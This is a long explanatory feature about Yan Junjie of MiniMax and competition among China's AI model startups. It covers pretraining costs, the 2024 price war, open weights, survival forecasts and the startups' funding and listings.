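# Yan Junjie on competition and survival among China's AI model startups

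## The six startups and how their paths divided

Yan Junjie is a Chinese computer vision researcher who rose to vice president at SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition. In December 2021 he left to found MiniMax, a Shanghai startup that builds its own large AI models and sells apps and services based on them. He has since said publicly that few companies of this kind can last, and he put the number at five.

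MiniMax belongs to a group that the Chinese press calls the "six tigers". The other five are Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot AI, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. All six set out to build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that many products can run on. By late 2026 four were still building them, while Baichuan had turned to medicine and 01.AI to software for company managers.

### The founders and their first plans

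Zhipu, the oldest of the six, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in June 2019. According to Liu's *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, a January 2025 cover story in Caixin Weekly, it produced the first language model that a Chinese startup pretrained itself, in August 2022. Zhipu wanted to be China's OpenAI and sold to both companies and the public. MiniMax started with a consumer app called Glow, in which people chatted with invented characters.

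The other four date from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google and Meta, started Moonshot with a small team and a chatbot, Kimi, that could take in very long documents. Wang Xiaochuan, who had built the search and typing-software company Sogou, founded Baichuan and aimed its models at finance, education and healthcare. Kai-Fu Lee, once head of Google in China, founded 01.AI on the idea that a Chinese company with few chips had to train cheaply and own everything from the computing infrastructure to the app. Jiang Daxin left a vice presidency at Microsoft for StepFun, which soon worked with the phone makers Oppo and Honor.

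The startups' strongest domestic rivals were the big tech firms: the online retailer Alibaba, the search company Baidu, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat. Alibaba and Tencent were also shareholders. Both invested in Baichuan and Moonshot, and Tencent has invested in StepFun three times. Such stakes make sense for a firm with a cloud business, since startups that train models buy a lot of computing. ByteDance was mainly a competitor. According to Liu, its assistant Doubao had become the largest AI app in China by November 2024.

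### Why pretraining is the bill a startup wants to avoid

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict how a text will continue. Pretraining is the first stage of setting those numbers. A program uses the model to predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and the company pays the full cost before it knows whether the model is any good.

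Post-training shapes the pretrained model, for example by rewarding it when it solves a programming task. It has usually cost much less than pretraining, though companies now spend more on it than they used to. Moonshot, for example, describes its newest model as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more reward-based training added, according to the software directory TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Inference cost is the cost of the computing consumed each time the finished model is used. It grows with the number of customers, but companies can charge them for it.

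Open weights let a startup avoid the cost of pretraining. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download, run and further train them. A startup can then use someone else's model as its base and pay only for post-training and inference, which saves a lot of money. Wallstreetcn's *China's AI War* (2026), a summary of JPMorgan research, puts training of all kinds at 93% of Zhipu's computing costs in 2025 and reports the bank's forecast that this share will fall to 32% by 2030 as use of the models grows.

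Startups can also easily lose everything they spend on a model. *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的*, a July 2026 column on the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), cites estimates that circulated in 2024: at least $40 million to $50 million for a Chinese company to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-4, and more than $700 million in chips alone for a GPT-5-class model. According to a member of a big tech firm's pretraining group cited in the column, startups feared they would spend all their money matching GPT-4, only for OpenAI or a Chinese giant to release an equally good model and make the spending worthless.

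A company that skips pretraining and builds on other developers' models has to wait for their next release, and its rivals can download the same models. In 2024 nobody in the industry knew how much these drawbacks would matter.

### The crowded field and the price war

Money was plentiful at first. The Chinese press called 2023 the "battle of a hundred models". According to Wallstreetcn, JPMorgan counted more than 200 capable and well-funded developers at the peak and fewer than ten by February 2026. Baichuan raised $50 million at its founding, $300 million in October 2023, and another 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in July 2024, at a valuation of roughly 20 billion yuan. By the end of 2024, investors also valued Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot at more than 20 billion yuan each.

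In March 2024 Zhu Xiaohu, managing partner of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures, told Tencent News that he would not invest in any of China's AI model companies because they had neither data nor uses for their models.

Two months later DeepSeek, a Hangzhou research company that was not one of the six, caused the price of using a model to collapse. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund. On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of a model called V2 and offered access at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). At the time, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, roughly seventy times as much.

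V2's design explains much of the gap. The model has 236 billion parameters but uses only about 21 billion of them for each token, so each answer needs much less computing than the model's size suggests. DeepSeek also found a way to compress the data a model stores about a conversation, which let one chip serve many more users at a time.

Zhipu cut its prices within days. On 15 May ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models by 97% and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent made one of its models free soon after. For these four large companies, the lost income was trivial compared with what they earned from advertising or online retail, and a cheap model might bring in cloud customers. Use of ByteDance's Doubao model grew more than 33-fold in the seven months to mid-December 2024.

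A startup had no other business to absorb the cut. Baichuan may have been among the better earners that year. A former employee told 钛媒体 that its income from selling access to its models passed 100 million yuan, about $14 million. According to the same account, this was far less than the cost of training them.

### Two companies step back

In October 2024 the Chinese press reported that two of the six had given up pretraining. 01.AI seemed likely to be one of them, although it released a new model of its own that month. In early January 2025 further reports said that Alibaba was buying 01.AI's pretraining team. Lee denied any acquisition, but he announced a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud division and said that 01.AI would stop pursuing the very largest models while continuing to train smaller ones.

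*百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet 达摩财经, reports that 01.AI turned from large models to specialised business applications in 2025, and names four co-founders who left around that time. Lee appointed a new management team in October 2025. In July 2026 the company released AI tools for bosses, sales staff and investment managers. Lee told employees that 01.AI had booked 500 million yuan of orders in 2025 and earned 250 million yuan (about $35 million) in audited revenue, and that orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026. The revenue figure is more reliable than the order figures because orders are promises to buy.

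DeepSeek delivered its second shock about two weeks after Lee's statement, when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came close to o1, OpenAI's leading model of that type, in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek again published the weights. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3, which Liu notes was pretrained on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for V3's training cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

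The best argument for quitting pretraining had been that only a giant could pretrain a first-rate model, but DeepSeek, a company of modest size, had just done it with R1. Yet anyone could now download R1 for free, so a startup with a worse model had little reason to keep spending money on its own. DeepSeek also had more freedom than the six because it had no outside investors asking when they would get their money back.

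The big tech firms responded by spending more. The Wire China observed in July 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had redoubled their work on models since January, while many smaller firms had cut back their ambitions. In June, *MiniMax and Moonshot Intensify AI Race as IPO Pressure Mounts* (Zhang, 2025) described investors losing confidence in DeepSeek's smaller rivals and senior staff leaving Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI for larger companies. By then, five of the six startups were preparing to go public.

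Baichuan's exit is better documented than 01.AI's. On 8 March 2025 the technology site DoNews carried an unconfirmed report, in its running file on the company, *百川智能*, that Baichuan had stopped training new general models, dropped its sales to businesses and was focusing entirely on medicine. In April Wang wrote to all staff that the company had spread itself too thin and would now bet on medical AI. 钛媒体 reports that nearly all his co-founders objected and that he overruled them. Wang has since treated the matter as settled. In May 2026 he told reporters that staying in the race to build general models was one possible choice, and that even a glorious listing would not have made him less anxious.

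Cost and the price war contributed heavily to both departures, so R1 alone doesn't explain either. Lee had announced his retreat before R1 was released, and former Baichuan employees say the company was already arguing over general models in 2024.

Baichuan still makes models, but narrower ones, for medicine. It built its 2025 medical model, M2, on weights that Alibaba had released, an example of the saving described above. Its current products are a newer medical model, M4, and a family-doctor app called Baixiaoyi. At WAIC, the annual AI conference in Shanghai, it showed versions for cancer and children's medicine that it had developed with leading Beijing hospitals and was testing in clinics, according to 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026). Its possible customers are patients, drug companies and hospitals, but 达摩财经 doubts that enough of them will pay, since Alibaba's affiliate Ant and others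 already offer health assistants. Ru Liyun, the last of Wang's co-founders still at the company, has now left.

Ru had wanted Baichuan to concentrate on programming. In hindsight that looks like the opportunity Baichuan missed, because coding became the first use of AI agents to earn serious money, and the companies with the strongest general models benefited most. 钛媒体 concludes that the industry was half right in 2024, because AI did need concrete uses but the quality of the base model still limited what those uses could be. The column relies on unnamed former employees who have reason to feel vindicated, but the later fortunes of Zhipu and Moonshot support its conclusion.

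### The field in late 2026

| Company | Pretraining general models? | Main business | Funding or listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | Models installed on customers' own machines; coding models | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes | Consumer apps and access to its models, largely abroad | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Moonshot | Yes | Kimi assistant; large open-weight models | $3.5 billion raised by July 2026; has filed for Hong Kong |
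| StepFun | Yes | Models for phones and cars; its own phone | Over 20 billion yuan raised in 2026; listing reportedly paused |
| Baichuan | No, since 2025 | Medical models and a family-doctor app | Private; raised 5 billion yuan in July 2024 |
| 01.AI | Left the race for the largest models in 2025 | AI tools for company managers | Private; 250 million yuan of revenue in 2025 |

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax's a day later. According to JPMorgan figures reported by Wallstreetcn, 85% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on the premises of customers such as banks and government bodies, at a gross margin of 59%. Selling access to its models over the internet made no gross profit. JPMorgan expected Zhipu to need around 5 billion yuan of outside funding in both 2026 and 2027 and to turn profitable by 2029.

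Its standing changed because its models proved good at programming. In June its market value passed HK$1 trillion, about $128 billion. By September it had fallen to $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Such a rapid fall is better evidence of investors' mood than of the company's chances of survival.

Moonshot has come closest to the American leaders. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and later that month published the weights. American technology shares fell on the news, and a White House official accused the company of having trained the model on restricted Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars, reports that Moonshot sought at most US$2 billion and raised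 US$3.5 billion at a valuation of US$35 billion. That valuation is more than a hundred times the company's annualized revenue in June, which was US$300 million according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

The follow-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53, and that it cost half as much to use as Opus. No previous model with open or promised weights had ranked so high relative to frontier models, and eighteen months earlier, giving up on models of this size had seemed prudent. Moonshot released the weights within two weeks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

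StepFun has tied its models to hardware. The company says they run on more than 42 million phones and other devices, according to the business column 节点财经. The column's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) argues that a phone maker will not switch suppliers as readily as a programmer who buys the cheapest access. StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January and nearly $2.5 billion in May. Its revenue was close to 500 million yuan in 2025, and it expected about 1.2 billion in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). It announced its own phone in July and was reportedly reorganising into a model business and a device business in August, according to TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026).

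DeepSeek, once set apart by its independence, has meanwhile turned to outside investors. China Money Network put its valuation at around $74 billion in September, above those of Zhipu and Moonshot. The six startups now compete with DeepSeek for capital as well as users.

That capital is getting harder to raise on the stock market. Moonshot has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion. In September it was also weighing a second listing in Shanghai because of its need for cash and the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026). Listing on the mainland may be no quicker. Mainland exchanges accepted only six new applications between July and early November, after 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools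 in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax, which want mainland listings in addition to their Hong Kong ones, face the same slowdown.

StepFun's obstacle is political. According to a summary on 鉅亨網's *階躍星辰* news page, Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 that the company had suspended its Hong Kong plans after Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, fell in an anti-corruption investigation. Regulators are now reviewing the technology investments that Chen supported.

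## How many model companies Yan expects to survive

Yan told the news site Sina Technology at WAIC in July 2024 that only five large model companies would remain in the world, and that he did not know how many of them would be Chinese. ByteDance and Alibaba had slashed their prices less than two months earlier. Wen, who reported the conversation, does not name the five or say when the rest would be gone. Yan also did not define "large model company", which could mean every company that pretrains a general model or only those whose models rank among the world's best.

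A worldwide total of five would leave little room for Chinese companies. In mid-2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all training leading models in the United States. If those four survived, only one place would remain for ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, the six tigers and everyone else.

The field has not shrunk to the number of companies Yan expects. In September 2026, the top thirteen places in Artificial Analysis's ranking included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to 范's *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (2026). That is six companies, not counting Google or ByteDance. But Yan's forecast has no date, so it can't be proved wrong yet.

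### The argument from the mobile internet

Yan thought it misleading to look at the startups on their own, because the internet giants were in the same market and were probably the more dangerous competitors. He pointed to China's shift from computers to phones, when Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were already established. He estimated that newcomers from that period, such as ByteDance and the food delivery company Meituan, made up only about 40% of the mobile sector's market value. He expected newcomers to do worse in AI, where the split between older companies and startups might be 7:3, 8:2 or even 9:1.

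The table applies these ratios to a market of 100 units. It adds the assumption, which Yan did not make, that the five survivors are three older companies of equal size and two startups of equal size.

| Older companies : startups | All older companies | All startups | Each of three older companies | Each of two startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:4 (mobile internet) | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 7:3 | 70 | 30 | 23.3 | 15 |
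| 8:2 | 80 | 20 | 26.7 | 10 |
| 9:1 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 5 |

At 6:4 the five companies are the same size. At 9:1 each older company is six times as large as each startup.

The number five does not follow from any of this. Yan offered the ratios as a forecast of how companies would divide the market, and in Wen's report he does not derive the number of survivors from them. That number probably also depends on the fixed cost of staying competitive. Suppose the units are yearly revenue and a competitive model costs each company 8 units a year. Both startups can pay at 6:4 but not at 9:1, where a single startup could pay only if it had all 10 units. A larger market could also support more startups. If it grew to 400 units and the cost stayed at 8, two startups could survive on a tenth of it. Yan argues that research need not become more expensive, and if he is right, even his worst ratio leaves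 room for a startup.

The historical comparison is weaker than the arithmetic. Yan's 40% refers to market value, which is what investors think a whole company is worth, and Tencent's value includes games and payments as well as anything that might count as the mobile sector. ByteDance had not listed its shares, so any total including it relied on private valuations. Market values also change too quickly to be a good measure of who is winning. MiniMax's passed HK$410 billion at its peak, by 范's account, and had fallen to HK$54.9 billion by early November 2026, according to 汤's *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (2026). A calculation of the startups' share of the AI market would have given MiniMax more than seven times as much weight at the peak as in November.

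Yan's argument also relies on only one past transition, which can support a more hopeful reading. He counts ByteDance as a newcomer in his mobile example and as a giant in his AI forecast. ByteDance began with nothing in the mobile transition and is now among the competitors that startups fear most. An investor who had backed it would have done well even though newcomers as a group took only 40%.

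Yan said that older companies that embraced AI would take a larger share, but Wen reports no further explanation of why AI should be harder on newcomers than phones were. The most likely explanation is cost. A founder could build a phone app cheaply and raise money once people used it, whereas a model company has to pay for pretraining first. The price war had also just shown that the giants could give away what startups needed to sell. These are good reasons to expect a worse split for startups than 6:4, but they aren't enough to choose between 7:3 and 9:1, and startups would earn three times as much under the first as under the second.

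### What others expected

Zhu Xiaohu, the investor who had refused to back any of China's model companies, was gloomier. He predicted that no independent model company would exist in five years, by about 2029. When Sina Technology put this to Yan, who runs such a company himself, he replied that it was indeed a big challenge. His answer fits his own forecast, since all five of his survivors could be giants. Zhu has also said that the best outcome for the six tigers would be for large companies to buy them, according to Huang's *MiniMax Talks About the Survival Battle of Large Models* (2024). Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed in Hong Kong instead, but Zhu's five years are only half over.

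In 2023, the year he founded 01.AI, Kai-Fu Lee told the technology news site The Information that China's startups were in a "qualifying round" in which each had to prove that it could build a good model. Those that passed, he said, would then compete over revenue and eventually profit.

By March 2025, 01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to dominate in China, and thought the United States might have four leaders: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025) reports that he considered DeepSeek to have the most momentum and said investors in both countries were turning from costly foundation models to applications.

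Lee's list leaves out all six tigers, including his own company. He had given up on the largest models two months earlier, so the forecast also justified a decision he had already made. His forecast is easier to check than Yan's because he named companies. In the September 2026 ranking, the best models from Zhipu and Moonshot, two of the startups he left out, came seventh and ninth. Alibaba, one of his three Chinese winners, had its best model in thirteenth place. Meta, which Lee had left off his American list, had a model in the top six. The ranking compares model quality, so it cannot settle which companies will survive.

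Lee's list is also relevant to Yan's ratios, because four of its seven companies (DeepSeek, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) were founded to build AI. The other three, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance, are older internet businesses. New companies could therefore make up most of the survivors and still hold a small part of the market's value. In China, however, the only company on Lee's list from outside the giants was DeepSeek, which was backed by a hedge fund at the time.

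In December 2024, Liu Hua, a vice president of MiniMax, told Huang that only a handful of companies would keep building foundation models and that more would move to applications. His reason was that few companies had the computing power, research staff and money to develop the next generation of models. Yan gives no reason in his reported remarks for expecting a small number. Liu Hua was more hopeful than Yan about who would be left, and expected both outstanding large companies and excellent startups to remain.

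He thought MiniMax had a good chance because it was already earning money and had the support of large companies such as Tencent. But he said this at a press event alongside a manager from Tencent's cloud business, which supplied MiniMax with computing power. Even if a startup survives for years with a large company's help, that doesn't show that a startup can compete with large companies on its own.

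### Yan's case against an AI monopoly

A year after the Sina interview, Yan returned to WAIC with a more optimistic message. In his July 2025 keynote, which MiniMax (2025) published in English, he said no one would monopolize AI. He gave three reasons: companies train models towards different goals, advanced systems combine several models, and open models are catching up with closed ones.

The speech does not contradict the forecast, because a market with five companies is not a monopoly. Even in the bottom row of the table, where two startups share a tenth of the market, no company has a monopoly. Yan's emphasis did change, from how much the giants would take from companies like his in 2024 to a future that many would share in 2025, when MiniMax was preparing to go public. His three reasons did not mention the size of the companies involved, and whether they give startups any protection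 is a separate question.

A company that rewards its model for correct code will get a different model from one that rewards warm conversation. Yan expected such differences to last because they reflect what each organisation values. But this variety doesn't require many companies that can build a model from scratch. A large company can train one model for programmers and another for companionship, and a specialist can adapt someone else's model. In September 2026 HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model made by further training MiniMax's open M3, as 范 reports.

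The argument about combined systems is more useful to a startup. An AI agent can split a job into parts and send each part to whichever model does it best or most cheaply, so a supplier can win some of the work without having the best model overall. Mars Xue (2026), another MiniMax vice president, says the note-taking service Notion added MiniMax's model to its agent alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But customers who can easily add a supplier can also easily drop it, and ByteDance or Google could sell every model in the system.

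In the speech, Yan allowed that the best performance might still come from closed models and said only that open ones were catching up quickly. Much of the evidence since then compares China with the United States. This is a rough substitute for comparing open and closed models, because the leading Chinese developers mostly publish their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their leading models private. 汤 cites Arena scores from Stanford University's AI Index. Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464.

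Stanford describes this as a gap of 2.7%, but a percentage means little on this scale, where the difference in points predicts how often one model beats the other. A model that leads by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the comparisons. A lead of 39 points gives about 56%, so voters would still have preferred the Chinese model's answer in about 44 cases out of 100.

Harder tests show a clearer American lead. The top six models in the September ranking all came from outside China, although Moonshot's K3.1 Pro climbed close to the top the following month. In a November 2026 interview, Yan said that Chinese and American models had improved at about the same pace over the past three years, and that the last 5% of the gap might be harder to close than the first 95%, as 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026) reports. This is a more cautious claim than the one he made in 2025, because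 improving at the same pace does not narrow the gap.

Even if open models do catch up, startups may not benefit. Alibaba publishes weights too, and a free model from Alibaba weakens both a closed monopolist and a startup that sells access to its own model. Open weights protect customers, who can always run the model themselves, but they also expose the companies that make them to low-priced competition.

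For these three reasons, several companies will probably last, but they could all be large. Of the three, only the mixing of models from different suppliers gives small companies an opportunity that large ones cannot simply copy, and that opportunity is limited.

Yan's colleague Xue came closest to combining Yan's two statements in a talk that the Shanghai Forum published in July 2026. He said that the number of companies able to launch leading models was still shrinking, that he expected no new ones, and that, unlike internet search, the industry would not end up with one or two winners. He expected a "high single-digit number", which suggests seven to nine. His estimate does not replace Yan's figure of five. Yan gave no number in his 2025 speech, and 字母榜's account of the November interview contains neither a new number nor the names of any survivors.

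Xue also disagreed with the reasoning behind Yan's ratios. He pointed out that several American and Chinese giants had spent heavily and still had no leading model, and concluded that the main barrier was how fast a company could keep improving. If he is right, the older companies have less of an advantage than Yan supposed in 2024. However, a MiniMax executive would be likely to make this argument anyway, because the company by then had shareholders to reassure.

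### Who should own AGI

Yan also believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should not belong to any one company, country or organisation, a principle that is easy to confuse with his forecasts. He defines AGI as AI that can develop new theories and that new scientific breakthroughs mainly depend on. In the 2025 speech he combined the prediction and the principle, saying that AGI would not come from one company alone and that it should belong to everyone. 杨's *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* (2026) reports that he repeated the principle in the November interview, his first on an English-language podcast. The host was an investment manager at Scottish Mortgage, a British fund that owns MiniMax shares.

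His reason is that the technology is too important for a single owner, and that the users, developers and researchers who help improve a model should share in what it can do. This is why the company's slogan is "Intelligence with everyone" rather than "for everyone". The principle doesn't imply that any particular number of companies will survive, because five companies could keep AGI to themselves and a monopolist could publish its weights for everyone to use.

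In practice, MiniMax shares access to its models. Anyone can download the weights of H3, its video model, but a business whose products earn more than $20 million a year using it needs the company's written permission, according to 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax*. The licence also restricts where people may use the model, and MiniMax keeps the component that interprets complex mixed inputs on its own servers. These restrictions are normal for a company that needs revenue, but the arrangement falls well short of common ownership. Yan has promised to keep publishing weights until AGI arrives, which leaves open what MiniMax would do with AGI itself.

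## How Yan thinks a startup can compete with ByteDance and Alibaba

Yan's plan rests on the belief that a model company wins by improving its model and that most other spending is a distraction. He explained this in four long interviews. The first two were with the Chinese business publication LatePost in January 2025 and on the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao's podcast that December. The others were with the state-run *Global Times* in January 2026, soon after MiniMax listed, and on Scottish Mortgage's *Invest in Progress* in the autumn.

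### Users and advertising

Yan told LatePost that China's AI industry had made a huge mistake for two years. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025) quotes him in English as saying that the mistake was "the belief that more users equals faster model improvement", and that it led companies to spend enormous sums on advertisements to bring people to their apps.

The belief made sense on the mobile internet. When someone watches a short video to the end, ByteDance gets a direct sign of what that person likes and can choose the next video better. A question typed into a chatbot is less useful for training, because the right answer doesn't come with it. A developer doesn't need any users to get harder problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek is good evidence for Yan's view, since it built R1 before it had a popular app.

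After Moonshot began advertising heavily, China's top ten AI apps ran more than 6.25 million ads, worth about 1.5 billion yuan ($210 million) at market rates, according to figures from the advertising tracker AppGrowing cited by KrASIA. That is about 38 times DeepSeek's estimate for the computing that trained V3. The ratio is rough, but the money would have paid for a lot of research. Some of it went to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app. A startup that advertised there was paying its strongest competitor, while ByteDance could promote Doubao on its own platform.

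A lack of users doesn't explain Yan's view, because MiniMax's companion app Talkie had nearly 30 million monthly users in December 2024. He acted on that view in 2025, when MiniMax cut its sales and marketing costs by 40% and raised research spending by 33.8%, according to the brokerage site Longport.

Still, usage can improve a model. On MiniMax's results call in March 2026, Yan said that employees' daily work with AI agents showed where even the best models fell short, and that these failures shaped the next models. The wording is approximate because it comes from a machine-made English transcript in 業績會第一現場's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*. His claim to the contrary therefore holds best for large numbers of casual users that a company has paid to attract. A few thousand programmers who give a model difficult work are more useful to its developer.

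ByteDance would have an advantage even if it learned nothing from Doubao's users, because those users are still potential customers. Sacra, an investment research firm, points out in a short note, *Vertical Integration Enables AI Dominance*, that the big tech firms can put AI into products people already use every day and subsidise it from their other businesses. Yan's point about model quality doesn't address these advantages.

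### The model as the product

Yan's response is to avoid competing for general consumers. He told the *Global Times* that the real product is the model, because people want intelligent content from an AI company, whether text, video or sound. On this view, an app is only a way to deliver the model to people, and Yan has dismissed daily active users (DAU) as a "vanity metric".

Yan's view of DAU makes economic sense. Each additional user costs a social media app very little and brings in advertising income, but a company with a free chatbot pays for computing every time a user sends a message, so its losses can rise with its DAU.

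Better models also make new products possible, which advertising can't do. According to TMTPost's *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years* (2024), Yan said at WAIC in July 2024 that many Chinese models got 60–70% of tasks wrong, against 30–40% for GPT-4, and that reducing errors was the most critical problem. Errors compound when a job has several steps. If a job has three steps that must all succeed, and errors at each step are independent, a model that is wrong 65% of the time finishes about 4% of such jobs, while one that is wrong 35% of the time finishes about 27%.

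On the March call, Yan said that MiniMax had firmly decided in 2023 not to build a general assistant like Doubao or ChatGPT, because it could offer nothing unique there. MiniMax ran a general chatbot in China, Hailuo AI, in 2024, so the decision must have been less firm than he said. But the company has put more effort into companion apps, video and agents, where ByteDance's lead in users matters less.

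The weakness of this view is that distribution channels can last longer than models. ByteDance can replace the model inside Doubao and keep its users, while a startup with an excellent new model still has to find users. Yan relies on speed to make up for this. He told analysts that MiniMax had released three versions of its M2 model in 108 days. Frequent releases help with developers, who compare models often but can also drop a supplier quickly.

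Yan still cites user numbers. When the *Global Times* asked whether AI was a bubble, he pointed to MiniMax's 212 million users as evidence of real demand. That figure counted everyone the company had ever served, so it can never fall and is an even worse measure of how a product is doing than DAU. In March he suggested measuring an AI platform's value by multiplying the "density" of its intelligence by the number of tokens it processes. Intelligence density has no unit, and a company can increase the number of tokens by cutting its prices. Gross profit would be a better test of whether customers value the model.

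### Open weights for a company that is behind

MiniMax kept its language models closed until January 2025, when it published the weights of its MiniMax-01 series. Yan told LatePost that, if the company were starting over, "we would have gone open source on day one."

Yan thinks that if a startup's model is a little worse than the best closed one, customers have little reason to choose it unless the startup offers something the leading company won't. Open weights let customers keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their needs. Yan has compared this with phones, where Apple kept its operating system to itself and Android became its main rival because any manufacturer could use it.

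Open weights also bring in work that MiniMax doesn't have to pay for. In the autumn podcast, Yan said that people had downloaded MiniMax's H3 video model about 25 million times in a month, and that outside developers had made around 300 models from it within two weeks, according to 字母榜. The American company fal.ai trained a version that makes five seconds of video in three seconds. Because this is faster than playback, developers could build a round-the-clock AI broadcast that changes with viewers' requests. A company of 500 people could not have explored all these uses itself. But downloads are a poor measure of demand, since one developer can download a model many times and never pay MiniMax.

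The Android comparison suits Alibaba better than MiniMax. Google could give Android away because it earned money from search advertising and its app store. Alibaba can likewise publish its Qwen models and sell cloud computing to the companies that run them. MiniMax has no comparable business, and much of what it sells is access to models it also gives away.

Open weights did not make MiniMax unusual either, since Alibaba and DeepSeek were publishing theirs before January 2025. Sacra's *Quality per Dollar Squeezes MiniMax* argues that R1 then forced other developers to cut prices, open their models or both, while they still had huge computing bills. By 2025, a Chinese startup probably needed open weights just to get developers' attention. Open weights distinguished MiniMax more clearly from ByteDance, which kept its main Doubao models closed at the time.

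Yan's stronger argument for openness is that MiniMax needed a "technology brand", because, he told LatePost, technical progress drives the industry more than anything else. A year later he told the *Global Times* that talent was the industry's biggest barrier. Researchers can judge a company's work more easily when it publishes its models, so openness may help a small company recruit people who would otherwise join ByteDance.

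### Efficiency in place of spending

Yan welcomed falling prices during the 2024 price war. That makes sense for a startup only if its costs fall at least as fast as its prices. DoNews reported that he took the same position in the autumn of 2026, when he said MiniMax would become profitable by lowering inference costs, not by charging more. He had said on the March call that the cost of processing a million tokens with the M2 models had already fallen by more than half between December 2025 and February 2026.

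Cheap inference also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, the reward-based form of post-training, a model attempts each task many times. Each attempt uses inference, so a company that halves its inference cost can afford twice as many attempts. This is why Yan told MiniMax's partners on 6 December 2026 that extreme efficiency was a precondition for advancing the frontier as well as a way to save money, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026).

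MiniMax made such savings in its MiniMax-01 models by using a method called linear attention in most of each model. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times as much of this work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead, so doubling the length only doubles the work. About an eighth of each model kept the standard method. KrASIA reports that the models matched GPT-4o on several tests at a tenth of the computing cost.

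#### What the cost figures measure

In June 2025, MiniMax released MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model like DeepSeek's R1. The company put the cost of its reinforcement learning at about $530,000, the price of renting 512 Nvidia H800 chips for three weeks, or some 258,000 chip-hours at about $2 each. Sternlicht (2025), in *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*, reported the company's claim that M1 cost 200 times less to train than GPT-4.

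The two costs cover different amounts of work. KrASIA puts GPT-4's training cost at more than $100 million, which is about 190 times $530,000. If MiniMax calculated its ratio this way, it compared one stage of M1's training with all of GPT-4's. M1 was built on a MiniMax-01 model, so the company had already paid for most of the pretraining. The $530,000 figure shows that a startup with a good base model can afford to add reasoning to it, but not that a startup can build a leading model from scratch for that amount.

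In late 2025, Yan estimated that the best American companies were only about 5% ahead technically, while Chinese startups had spent between a fiftieth and a hundredth as much. A profile reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives roughly the same spending ratio for MiniMax. It says that MiniMax spent about $500 million from its founding to September 2025 and that OpenAI spent $40 billion to $55 billion, or 80 to 110 times as much. But OpenAI also had to serve hundreds of millions of users, so much of the difference reflects its size rather than wasteful research.

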